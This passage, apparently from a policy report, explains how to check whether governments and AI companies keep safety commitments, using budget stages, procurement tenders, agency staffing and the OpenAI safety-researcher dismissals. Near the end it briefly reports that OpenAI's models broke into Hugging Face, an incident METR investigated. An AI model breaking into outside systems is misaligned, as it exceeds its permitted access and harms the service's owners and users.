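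Filings are generally more reliable when they admit a risk than when they make a promise. Disclosing a risk protects a company from investors who later complain that nobody warned them, so its lawyers have good reason to list dangers. They also have reason to change "we test every model" to "we seek to test our models", which is almost impossible to prove false. The law also protects investors rather than the public, so if a company skipped a test and its share price didn't change, investors would have little to sue over.

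Consumer protection law covers a wider range of statements, including blog posts and policies, if they could mislead customers. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission had demanded documents from both companies, reportedly including material on safety incidents and safeguards. A subpoena gives an outsider the power to compare what a company said with its internal records, which no tracker can do, but it isn't a finding that anyone lied.

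That makes a false claim more likely to be exposed, and so riskier to make. The direct penalty may still be modest, because the agency generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, only for breaking a later order. Liability also gives companies a reason to make vaguer promises, since they can reduce their legal risk that way as well as by keeping their promises. If safety policies become less specific after the subpoenas, observers will lose some of the detail they need to check whether companies are following them.

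### False declarations

These notifications are useful only if the sender is at least roughly truthful, and a state can deceive others about its compliance on a large scale, as the Soviet Union did under the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union helped to negotiate it and ratified it, but secretly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people.

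In 1986 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to exchange information every year about their high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. The Soviet Union took part from 1987. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) describes how the Soviet government used its declarations to present a weapons programme as legitimate work. In most years fewer than half of the members have filed a declaration. An observer who judged compliance by whether a state filed would have trusted the Soviet Union more than dozens of countries that had no weapons programme.

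The first strong clue was an accident in 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A decade later Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain and described the programme. British and American experts visited several sites in 1991 and saw equipment that made little sense for peaceful research. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, and Russia's declaration that year admitted that it had existed. Meselson and colleagues then settled the cause of the outbreak in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994). They mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory.

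The evidence of the deception came from an accident, a defector, site visits and a map of the victims, not from a closer reading of the declarations. The admission came 13 years after the outbreak. An AI company is much easier to investigate than a closed military state, since its employees can change jobs, talk to journalists and sue. The AI Act also allows fines for giving regulators incorrect or misleading answers, while the convention had no comparable penalty.

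But the Act has a similar weakness. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, warns that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The AI Office has set up a channel for whistleblowers, as Mätzler notes. Setting up a channel takes little effort, so a formal request or inspection that began with an employee's tip would be a better sign.

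## Money: budgets, disbursement and public procurement

A law can create an AI testing institute, but the institute can't do its work until it has money for staff, computers and contractors. Public money goes through several stages, and announcements often don't distinguish between them. A minister who "invests £100 million in AI safety" may have promised the money, asked parliament for it, obtained it or spent it.

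A *pledge* is a public promise of money, and a *budget request* is a proposal that the legislature provide it. An *appropriation* is a law that lets an agency spend money on a stated purpose. An *obligation* is a binding agreement to pay, such as a signed contract, and *disbursement* is the payment itself. The US Congress often passes a separate *authorisation*, which creates a programme and sets the amount that later appropriations may give it, but provides no money.

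| Stage | Where the US publishes it | Where the UK publishes it | Usual timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | Press releases, executive orders | Ministerial announcements, Spending Reviews | Any time |
| Request | President's budget, agencies' submissions to Congress | Main Estimates | US: due in February for a year that starts in October, often late. UK: around May, for a year that started in April |
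| Appropriation | Appropriations acts and the statements that explain them | Supply and Appropriation Acts | US: due by October, often months late. UK: usually July |
| Obligation | The USAspending database, later budget submissions | Contract and grant notices | Weeks to more than a year after the appropriation |
| Disbursement | USAspending | Monthly lists of payments over £25,000, annual accounts | Within a month for salaries, years for buildings |

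How much a budget stage reveals depends on the country. The British government normally controls the House of Commons, which almost never rejects its spending plans, so a figure in a Spending Review is already close to a decision. In the United States, an agency's request is a weaker guide to the final amount. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the US government's AI testing centre, requested $831.9 million for the 2026 fiscal year (NIST, 2025). Congress gave it $1.847 billion. About $663 million of that was for projects picked by members of Congress, but the rest was 42% more than NIST had requested.

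US federal funding also tends to arrive late. The 2027 fiscal year began on 1 October 2026, but the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five of its funding bills only on 12 November. Agencies were then operating under a stopgap law that ran until 11 December, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Under a stopgap, agencies generally continue at the previous year's rate and can't start anything new. The lack of extra spending on AI testing that November was therefore almost no evidence of anyone's intentions.

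### The US centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. The Trump administration has renamed it twice, most recently as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Sources give different figures for its 2026 budget. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) puts it at $10 million a year, while NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* gives a base of $11 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at about $15 million, which includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government fund for modernising technology.

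Even the $10 million isn't guaranteed. The statement accompanying the 2026 appropriation, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, gives "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research but "up to" $10 million to the centre. Because "up to" sets only a maximum, an administration that wanted to underfund the centre could give it $2 million and still follow the instruction.

An agency may also fail to use the money it is given. For 2025, Congress appropriated $51.0 million for NIST's AI work, which includes the centre, and NIST obligated $38.2 million, or 75%. It obligated 97% of its money for quantum work and 98% for biotechnology. NIST can carry unused research money forward, and it planned to obligate $70.0 million on AI in 2026 against an appropriation of $56.0 million, so most of the unobligated money seems to be delayed rather than lost. The figures don't show how much of the delay was at the centre.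 But a year's delay matters in a field that moves this quickly, and anyone who used the appropriation to measure NIST's AI activity in 2025 would have overestimated it by about a third.

For 2027 the administration wants to raise the centre's budget by $16 million, to $27 million, while cutting NIST as a whole by more than half. Because other programmes would have to shrink, this is a better sign of priority than the same increase in a growing budget, though it is still only a request. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill, approved unanimously by a House committee in June, that would authorise $20 million a year until 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient", proposed $100 million and then withdrew the amendment. By mid-2026, official proceedings therefore included four different amounts for the centre ($10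 million, $20 million, $27 million and $100 million), of which only the $10 million had been appropriated.

In its budget request, NIST specifies what the extra money should buy, which is unusual and helpful. The centre would publish eight rapid testing reports on leading AI models in 2027 with the increase, and four without it. But Transformer reports that the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments in June 2026, and ABC News was still describing the halt in November. If the halt continues, the centre could receive all $27 million and spend it on competent testing, yet publish none of the reports it uses as its own measure. Transformer's sources say that testing has continued, so the missing reports are better evidence about openness than about whether the work is being done.

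### The British and Canadian institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute has larger and steadier funding. At the June 2025 Spending Review, the government gave it £240 million, which Civil Service World's *Spending Review* lists as part of £2 billion for the national AI plan. That October, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published yearly figures showing that the institute's annual budget was due to fall by 9% even before inflation, from £66 million in 2025–26 to £60 million in each of the next four years (DSIT, 2025). According to a footnote, the money was to "maintain current operations".

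Paying £60 million a year to keep a working institute open after the launch still counts as carrying out the commitment, and four years of planned funding is more than its American counterpart has. But an observer who counted the £240 million as new effort would have concluded that funding was rising when it was falling.

On 24 October 2026 the government announced another AI package in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Ingham (2026) reported in *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* that it includes £120 million for the institute. If that is spread over three years on top of the existing plan, the institute's annual budget rises by two-thirds, to £100 million. But £120 million also equals two years of funding under the existing plan, so the figure alone doesn't show whether any of the money is new.

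Readers can find out by comparing the institute's line in the next budget documents with the £60 million. This may be hard because the institute is moving to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, as Computer Weekly reports. A budget line that moves between departments, and is perhaps merged with another, can easily look like a cut or an increase.

Budgets also change during the year. In its mid-year revision for 2025–26, DSIT put its day-to-day budget at £1,178 million, nearly three times the Spending Review figure, while its much larger capital budget shrank by 1.2%. The department had warned that its research figures were a guide and might not match final spending. Beyond the Vote (2026) dates the memorandum accompanying the department's main funding request for 2026–27 to 14 May, six weeks after the year began.

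Final spending appears in the annual accounts, which DSIT (2026) published on 14 July, three and a half months after the financial year ended. According to the report's overview, the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models and grown to over 100 technical staff, but the overview doesn't give the institute's spending. Payments to outsiders can fill part of the gap. The institute set up a £5 million fund for security research, with grants of up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. If the fund is fully used, it will provide at least 25 grants, and universities usually announce the grants they receive.

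Comparisons between the British and American budgets need the same care, because the ratio depends on which figures are used. ABC News gives the US centre about one-eighth of the British budget, while Transformer says the British institute has almost six times the American one's funding. Both are probably right, since at $1.33 to the pound, £60 million is about eight times $10 million and £66 million is just under six times $15 million.

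Canada's AI Safety Institute is a smaller case. The government promised C$50 million over five years in its April 2024 budget and launched the institute that November, which was reasonably quick. The funding averages C$10 million a year, but that is a poor guide to the early years, when a new body is still hiring. Every quarter, Canadian departments publish their contracts above C$10,000, so observers can look for the institute's first purchases long before the annual accounts appear.

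| Date | Institute | Stage | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Canada | Pledge in a budget | C$50 million over five years |
| June 2025 | UK | Multi-year plan | £240 million over four years |
| January 2026 | US | Appropriation | Up to $10 million |
| April 2026 | US | Request | $27 million for 2027 |
| June 2026 | US | Proposed authorisation | $20 million a year |
| October 2026 | UK | Pledge | £120 million |

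None of these six figures is a payment.

### What a tender reveals

Salaries take up much of an institute's budget, but it also needs computers, software and outside experts, and governments have to buy most of these through a public process. A large purchase often starts with a market notice, in which the buyer tells suppliers what it plans to buy or asks for their advice. The buyer then publishes a tender specifying the work and the criteria for choosing a winner. The contract award, delivery and payment follow. The EU publishes its notices in Tenders Electronic Daily, the UK in Find a Tender, and the US in its System for Award Management.

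The whole process can easily take a year. EU rules normally give suppliers at least 30 days to submit an electronic bid in an open competition. Choosing a winner often takes months, and losing bidders then have about ten days to object before the buyer can sign the contract. After signing, the buyer has 30 days to publish the result. The buyer usually pays within a month or two of accepting the work.

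A market notice commits the government to nothing. A signed contract is much stronger evidence because the supplier can sue if the government backs out. The specification is also informative, because somebody who understands the task has to write it. Suppose two agencies each offer €1 million for "support on AI safety". One wants three workshops and a report on trends. The other wants a contractor to adapt a set of biological weapons tests to each new model within ten working days of getting access, hand over the code and train the agency's staff to run it. A contractor could complete the first job without anybody testing a model. The second makes sense only if the agency expects to have staff to train and access to models.

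The European AI Office's 2025 tender for technical assistance on AI safety is closer to the second kind. It offered €9.08 million in six lots. Five covered dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, wider risks to society, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Contractors were to work out how each harm might happen, build tests for it and monitor it. The sixth was for software to run tests on AI agents.

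The Commission published this tender well before August 2026, when it gained the power to demand access to models. The timing suggests that it meant to use its powers, since it would otherwise have had little reason to buy the tools in advance. But the sum is modest. An average lot of €1.5 million would pay for five specialists for perhaps two years. The Commission could also own excellent tests and never run them on a model that a company would rather not show it. The award notices are stronger evidence than the tender because they name the winner and the price of each lot. A formal evaluation that used the contractors' tests would be stronger still.

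An observer can use budget documents to work out which procurement notices to expect. Of the $16 million that NIST wants to add for its centre, about $5.1 million is for pay and benefits, $3.0 million for research contracts and $1.8 million for equipment. If Congress grants the money and no contracts for research or equipment appear within a year or so, that would be a fairly bad sign, though not a conclusive one, because agencies can buy computing power under existing agreements without a new tender and can keep sensitive purchases secret.

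### How much pledged money is paid

Too few AI safety funds exist to calculate what share of pledged money is paid, so the best evidence comes from aid and climate finance. In 2009 rich countries promised to provide or raise $100 billion a year for climate action in developing countries by 2020. According to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, they reached $83.3 billion in 2020 and first passed the target in 2022, two years late. That is a reasonable record for a promise that no court could enforce.

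Individual pledges can do much worse. The United States promised $3 billion to the Green Climate Fund in 2014. President Obama's administration paid $1 billion by January 2017, President Trump's paid nothing, President Biden's paid another $1 billion in 2023, and the second Trump administration cancelled the rest in 2025. After eleven years, two-thirds of the money had arrived, and the best predictor of a payment was who was president. This suggests that a multi-year AI pledge is less likely to be paid in full the more elections are held before the last payment is due.

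Donors may also fail to pay out money they have formally committed to a project. *Quantifying international public finance for adaptation in Africa* (Savvidou et al., 2021) found that between 2014 and 2018, donors paid out 46% of what they had committed to climate adaptation in Africa, compared with 96% for development finance in general. The UN Environment Programme's *Adaptation Gap Report 2023* found a smaller gap for developing countries as a whole, 66% compared with 98%.

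NIST's figures for 2025, with 75% for AI and nearly everything for the older fields, seem to show the same pattern. Some of the gap may arise because AI programmes are young and growing, rather than because governments are bad at spending money on new subjects. A growing programme makes many of its commitments too recently to have paid them. Suppose a new fund commits $10 million in its first year, $20 million in its second and $30 million in its third, and pays every commitment in full two years later. At the end of the third year it has paid $10 million out of $60 million, or 17%, although it will eventually pay everything.

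Aid also has to pass through foreign ministries, local partners and sometimes war zones, while an AI institute mostly pays its own staff and suppliers at home. The 46% would therefore be far too pessimistic a base rate for AI institutes. The delay probably does apply to them, as does the habit of announcing the commitment and saying little about the payment.

### Money that was spent, but not on the promise

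A payment is strong evidence only if it buys what the government promised. In 2023, Reuters found that governments had counted at least $3 billion toward the $100 billion climate pledge for projects with little or no connection to the climate. Italy had helped a retailer open chocolate and ice cream shops in Asia, the United States had lent money for a hotel expansion in Haiti, Belgium had supported a romantic film set in the Argentine rainforest, and Japan had counted a new coal power plant in Bangladesh. These governments had provided the money, and they had broken no rules by reporting it because the pledge came without agreed rules on what counted.

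"AI safety" is at least as loosely defined as "climate finance". The British package of October 2026 gives £415 million to four security programmes, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). The institute gets £120 million, biosecurity £165 million, a centre on software vulnerabilities £70 million and cyber defence £60 million. All four may be sensible, but counting the full £415 million as funding for testing AI models would overstate that funding by a factor of about three and a half.

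OpenAI and Anthropic are also to provide up to £200 million in resources for the new biosecurity lab. This figure is again a maximum, and the resources need not be cash. If a company gives computing time and values it at the price it charges customers, the gift may cost the company much less than its stated value.

Governments can also relabel existing money. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that a presidential order gave the White House budget office until 2 July 2026 to identify grant funding for "advanced AI vulnerability detection". Officials told to identify funding will naturally look first at existing programmes. If they rename a $20 million grant scheme for software security and the laboratories carry on with the same work, the total for AI safety rises by $20 million without any additional safety work. If the laboratories switch to testing AI models, AI safety gains, but some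 other kind of security research loses. An observer therefore has to find out whether the recipients are doing new work, as well as whether the money is new to the government.

### Money that was appropriated but withheld

Money that Congress has approved may still go unspent, because American presidents have some power to stop it. Under a 1974 law, the president can ask Congress to cancel an appropriation and freeze the money for 45 days while Congress decides. In August 2025, President Trump did this with $4.9 billion of foreign aid, so late in the fiscal year that much of the money would expire before the 45 days were over. The Supreme Court let the freeze stand while a lawsuit over it continued.

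The Stand Up for Science Foundation describes growing concern in Congress about agencies that delay, redirect or fail to spend research money. The foundation has an interest in the matter because it campaigns for research funding, but the Senate's draft bills for 2027 do contain new or stronger reporting requirements. For NIST's centre, the wording of its appropriation is a greater risk than a last-minute freeze, because NIST can keep unused research money from one year to the next. The phrase "up to" lets the administration give the centre less than the stated amount without formally withholding anything.

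An agency's operating plan, which sets out how it will divide its appropriation, gives the earliest sign that a commitment is underfunded. For example, the Senate's bill for health, labour and education agencies requires a plan within 45 days of the law taking effect, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*. If a similar plan for NIST listed its AI centre at $4 million, that would be a warning many months before the official spending figures came out.

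### Following one sum

The £120 million for the British institute is a good test case because most of the spending is still to come. If the institute's budget line for 2027–28 is still around £60 million, most of the supposedly new money was existing funding. If it is £100 million, the next step is to check who receives it. Payments to cloud providers and testing firms would fit the institute's purpose, but a large transfer to another department might only relabel an existing programme as the institute's.

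Spending also has to be judged by what it buys. The institute had tested more than 30 models by March 2026. If its spending rose by two-thirds over the next two years (an invented figure) and it tested the same number of models each year, no more thoroughly than before, the government would have kept its funding promise and got very little for it. The number of models tested can also mislead, because one deep investigation of a dangerous model may be worth more than ten routine ones. A better indicator is flaws that developers fixed because the institute found them. Transformer notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none by the American one. That is some evidence that the British money bought useful work, though developers choose which findings to mention.

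These checks take time, and the observer may have to give an opinion before the accounts are published. A reasonable rule is to raise confidence only slightly for a pledge or budget request, more for an appropriation that names the institute and sets a minimum amount, and a lot for contracts and payments for the promised work. In Britain, a yearly figure in a published plan can count for nearly as much as an appropriation.

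### Why company spending is harder to see

No parliament votes on an AI company's safety budget, and no public database lists its payments. Publicly traded American companies have to report their total research and development spending, but accounting rules don't require them to separate out safety. Even an honest company would find this hard, because engineers who teach a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests are also making a product that businesses will buy, and the same computers may be used to train a model and to test it. A company could add $50 million to its reported safety spending without changing anyone's work by reclassifying 100 such engineers at $500,000 each.

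A company's own figure for safety spending is of little use unless the company explains what it counts and uses the same definition every year. Promises of a fixed share of computing power have the same problem, and outsiders have so far had no way to measure that share. Staff numbers and contracts with outside evaluators are easier to check.

The reports that companies publish with new models can also give a rough minimum for spending on safety tests. If a report describes 40 biologists who each spent 200 hours trying to misuse a model, at $100 an hour, the company or its contractor must have spent about $800,000 on that test alone. A sharp fall in such estimates from one model to the next would be worth asking about, although the company might have automated the work.

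The recipient's records are sometimes better evidence than the giver's. American non-profits file public tax returns and British charities publish accounts, so a company's donation for safety research should appear in the recipient's filings. The resources OpenAI and Anthropic promised to the British biosecurity lab should likewise appear in the lab's accounts. If those accounts eventually record what the companies provided and how it was valued, they will be better evidence than either company's announcement.

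## Staffing and administrative capacity

Much of the money governments set aside for AI safety goes to salaries, but a budget can't guarantee that suitable people will apply or stay. Announcements about staff are also easy to overrate. If the government in the earlier example announces a head of testing for its institute, this could mean anything from a new title on an organisation chart to a full-time specialist who can insist on access to a model and has twenty people to examine it.

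Staffing signals come at five levels:

| Level | What has happened | Where an outsider can check | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named post | The organisation has announced a title | Organisation chart, job advertisement | A person |
| Filled post | Somebody holds the title | Official website, press release | Time to do the job |
| Full-time post | The holder has no other main job | The holder's other titles | Power over decisions |
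| Post with authority | The holder can stop or change something | Written rules, and cases where the holder used the power | Staff to do the work |
| Team that stays | Enough skilled people remain to repeat the work | Headcounts over several years, names on test reports | Evidence that the work reduces any danger |

The levels aren't strictly ordered, since a part-time official whom the minister trusts can have more authority than a full-time one whom nobody consults. But an announcement usually establishes only the first level or two, and an observer has to look up the rest.

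### Chief AI officers in US agencies

The US government offers the best evidence of how much these levels can differ. President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023. A memo from the White House budget office followed in March 2024, giving federal agencies 60 days to appoint a chief AI officer and 180 days to publish a plan for managing their own use of AI. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) examines what 266 agencies and sub-agencies had made public by 20 October 2024. These duties covered agencies' use of AI rather than companies' development of dangerous models, but a testing institute has to go through similar administrative steps.

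The study's percentages have several denominators, so they are easy to misread. The 35 large agencies in the table are the 24 major departments and agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act, plus 11 independent agencies with at least 1,000 employees.

| Signal | Number | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly named a chief AI officer | 33 | 35 large agencies | 94% |
| Publicly named a chief AI officer | 80 | 266 agencies and sub-agencies | 30% |
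| Published a plan, or a statement that it doesn't use AI | 30 | 35 large agencies | 86% |
| Officer also holds another senior job | 71 | 80 named officers | 89% |
| 2025 budget request mentions AI work | 94 | 266 agencies and sub-agencies | 35% |
| 2025 budget request gives AI its own line | 60 | 266 agencies and sub-agencies | 23% |
| Plan details how safeguards for generative AI work | 9 | 42 plans | 21% |

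All 24 major departments and agencies had named an officer and published a plan, but only 15 had explicitly asked Congress to fund the position. The appointment therefore hardly helps to tell large agencies apart. The budget request is the more promising indicator, although nobody has recorded which of the 24 went on to manage AI well.

Wang, Suzgun and colleagues report that 65% of agencies requested no specific AI funding. That figure counts only the 172 agencies and sub-agencies whose requests didn't mention AI work. Another 34 mentioned it without giving a separate amount, so 77% had no separate budget line for AI. Both figures probably overstate the neglect, because a parent department may have asked on behalf of its sub-agencies, and agencies had drafted most of their 2025 requests before the memo spelled out their duties.

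Outside the Department of Defense, agencies that asked for money to run the officer's office requested an average of $270,000, enough for one or two specialists. Twenty agencies asked for staff to support the officer, and none except Defense asked for more than nine people.

Whether it matters that an AI officer has a second job depends on the agency. Some officers told the researchers that combining roles was practical because deadlines were tight and an insider already knew the agency's systems. A small agency that uses AI to transcribe meetings may not need a full-time officer. Officers at larger agencies saw more benefit in a dedicated role, since questions from Congress, oversight bodies and journalists could leave less time for other work. An official with another main job who spends one working day in ten on AI gives it about 23 days a year, which seems very little for a department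 that uses AI to help decide who receives benefits.

Authority is harder to observe than working time. The memo required officers at the major agencies to hold a senior rank, but rank doesn't show whether anyone listens to them. The memo also let these officers exempt an AI system from the required safety practices, so a record of the exemptions they refused would be much better evidence of authority than their rank.

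### What the agencies' plans contained

Fewer plans covered the topics closest to practice. Of the 42 agencies that published a plan, 37 mentioned an internal body to govern AI, 25 reported guidance on generative AI (the kind that writes text or makes images), 14 reported safeguards for it, and 9 explained how those safeguards worked. The memo didn't require agencies to cover every point, so an agency may have had safeguards that it left out of its plan.

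The Social Security Administration blocked most employees from using outside generative AI services, while the State Department required a human to review everything that generative AI produced. An auditor could check the block in an afternoon, but the review rule depends on thousands of employees carefully reading what they are about to send.

Much of the wording in the agencies' plans came from a budget office template, which the researchers could reconstruct from sentences that recurred across the plans. They warn of a "culture of compliance theater", in which following the rules takes precedence over substance. Their interviews support this concern, but the researchers acknowledge that they measured formal compliance and can't say how well any of it worked.

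Few agencies expected in their plans to build a team focused on AI. While 37 of the 42 described training for existing staff, only 5 mentioned setting up such a team, and 7 more planned to expand one. Training is useful, but it is the easiest staffing commitment for an agency to make.

### Milestones met, order repealed

This was still a big improvement on the earlier record. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, examined two executive orders and a statute on AI from 2019 and 2020. In late 2022 they could verify implementation of fewer than 40% of the 45 requirements. About 88% of the agencies that probably had to publish an AI plan had not done so, and nearly half of agencies had published no list of their AI uses, including some that were demonstrably using machine learning. As with the company trackers, agencies may have done some of this work without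 publishing it.

Lawrence and colleagues blamed vague instructions and a shortage of expertise, staff and committed leaders. They cite one of the few large studies linking staffing to results, Bolton, Potter and Thrower's analysis of 22,000 regulations reviewed by a White House office. Vacant leadership posts, too few staff and heavy workloads made it harder for presidents to advance their priority rules. The study concerns regulation in general, but these effects should be at least as strong in AI, where qualified people are scarcer.

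Wang, Suzgun and colleagues compare the old rate of publishing plans (5 of 40 agencies) with the new rate (30 of 35). The comparison overstates the improvement a little because the new figure covers only large agencies and includes statements that an agency doesn't use AI. If sub-agencies count as part of their parent agencies, 55 of 86 agencies had published something, or 64%, which is still five times the old rate. The template, a standard web address and closer attention from the White House probably all helped. They made plans easier to publish but did much less to help agencies carry them out.

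The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found an even better record. Its report *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examined 13 of the more than 100 requirements in the 2023 order and rated all 13 as fully implemented. GAO had chosen requirements that were due by the end of March 2024, affected the whole government and had clear deliverables. Most of the 13 involved setting up a council, reviewing a policy or issuing guidance, and two only required officials to "consider" something. The ratings show that the White House and a few central agencies were working on the order, but they are a poor guide to progress on the remaining requirements.

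In December 2023, GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies on how to fully implement existing AI requirements. Agencies had implemented four of them by July 2025, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, three days after Stanford published the study of chief AI officers, and the budget office replaced the memo that April. The new memo kept the chief AI officer posts that the earlier policy had created. The duty to list AI uses also survived, because Congress had written it into law in 2022.

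An observer who saw the figures of 94% and 13 out of 13 in the autumn of 2024 could reasonably have concluded that the government was carrying out the order. The staffing data contained no sign of the repeal, but the Republican Party had promised it in its platform that July. Forecasting a government's commitment therefore requires estimating both whether officials will do the work and whether the policy will survive the next election. If those chances were 90% and 50%, and independent, the chance of both would be 45%.

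### The European AI Office

The EU's AI Act has a firmer legal basis than an executive order, and staffing is a more serious constraint on it. Stan (2026) put the evaluation unit of the European Commission's AI Office at 36 people in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, published just before the Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026.

Other counts differ. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that in June the Commission had told a member of the European Parliament that the Office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives 71 for the safety and compliance units together. The gap between 36 and 40 matters little, and could come from departures or from different ways of counting temporary staff.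 Quoting the total of 140 would be more misleading, because the Office also has units for AI in health, robotics and innovation, and most of its staff don't supervise the developers of advanced models.

Planned posts are even less reliable than headcounts. In autumn 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, the Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. By June 2026 it had grown by only about 15. In November 2025, MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported plans for 53 more. In July 2026, ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* described an expansion by 38 people, and at about the same time Politis reported that about 40 posts would become available during 2027. These four announcements add up to 166 new staff, more than the whole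 Office employed, but several of them probably describe the same posts.

Senior posts also stayed vacant for a long time. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser, who helps to evaluate models, closed in December 2024. In autumn 2025 that post and the post of head of the safety unit were still empty, even though the rules for general-purpose models already applied. By August 2026 the Office had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as its chief scientific adviser.

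The AI Office's slow hiring has much more to do with pay, lengthy recruitment and nationality constraints than with a lack of commitment. Transformer found recent job advertisements offering $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn millions. Recruitment takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Staff must be EU citizens, and there is informal pressure to balance nationalities. Britain's AI Security Institute can pay more than the usual civil service rates and hire from nearly anywhere. It had about 250 people by August 2025, around 90 of them technical, and at least two AI Office staff had moved there that year.

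Slow hiring is therefore fairly strong evidence of limited capacity but weak evidence of the Commission's intentions. The small team sent its first requests for information promptly, but evaluating models takes many more people. As a hypothetical example, if 18 of the 36 staff are busy with correspondence, incident reports and legal work, and a thorough evaluation takes six specialists three months, the other 18 could evaluate 12 models a year. That might cover each leading developer's main model once or twice, but not every release. Another 18 specialists would double that number, because the routine work wouldn't grow as fast. Contractors could also add capacity, though the Office needs its own experts to judge their work.

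Critics have proposed much larger teams. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 people in the safety and compliance units alone, according to Transformer. That is nearly three times the 71 they had in August 2026. A report by the campaign group Pour Demain, summarised by Lawfare, recommends at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. Both Voss and Pour Demain favour stricter enforcement, and the right number depends on how many models the Office plans to examine with its own staff. If the Commission filled all 40 extra posts, the two units would still have only about 111 people.

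The next staffing indicator is the expertise of the people who fill those posts. Forty lawyers would help with fines and court cases but could not test whether a model can plan a cyberattack.

### Safety teams in companies

AI companies rarely publish staffing figures that can be compared over time, but outsiders can count job advertisements, people listed as authors on test reports, and employees who describe their work on professional networking sites. These counts are rough indicators. For example, an advertisement that stays up for six months may mean that the company is expanding its team, that it can't find anyone, or that people keep leaving.

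A team's size is informative only relative to its workload. If a company's testing team grows from 20 to 30 people while the number of models it releases each year rises from two to eight, the number of testers per release falls by more than half. The team's share of all employees can mislead in the other direction, because hiring 2,000 salespeople lowers it without creating a need for more testers. Ten people with good software may also test more thoroughly than thirty without it, so a smaller team is a warning sign mainly when the published tests become less thorough as well.

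Reporting lines show whose interests the head of testing has to satisfy. If she reports to the executive in charge of the launch, she has to bring bad results to someone who may lose a bonus because of them. A direct line to the board gives her another way to report problems, provided the board is independent. In the share buybacks discussed earlier, companies followed through less when the chief executive had more power over the board. That is some reason to expect a reporting line to matter, though buybacks are very different from model testing.

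To understand what happens when safety and sales conflict, a reader needs to know more than the organisation chart shows, including who can delay a release, who can overrule that person, and whether either has ever done so. A company gives better evidence of its testers' authority by describing one launch they delayed, and for how long, than by announcing a new safety committee.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

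OpenAI has several such committees, and three of its former safety researchers publicly appealed to them in October 2026. News of their dismissal came out on 1 October. According to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, the company said they had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information. A week later the three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published a letter denying this. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), they addressed it to the company's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council.

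*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reported that the two sides disagree about the reason for the dismissals. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It didn't say which information was involved.

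Korbak said he was told he lost his job because of how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate how its models broke into Hugging Face, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on OpenAI's commitments to keep its models monitorable. The letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared, and Balesni wrote that he believed all three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests.

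Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the messages and the policies. Both sides have reputations to protect, and both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while trying to keep a safety promise. METR had already published a detailed report on the incident in late August, so OpenAI at least did not prevent the investigation. But a company that wanted to discourage frank conversations with evaluators could enforce its confidentiality rules unusually strictly.

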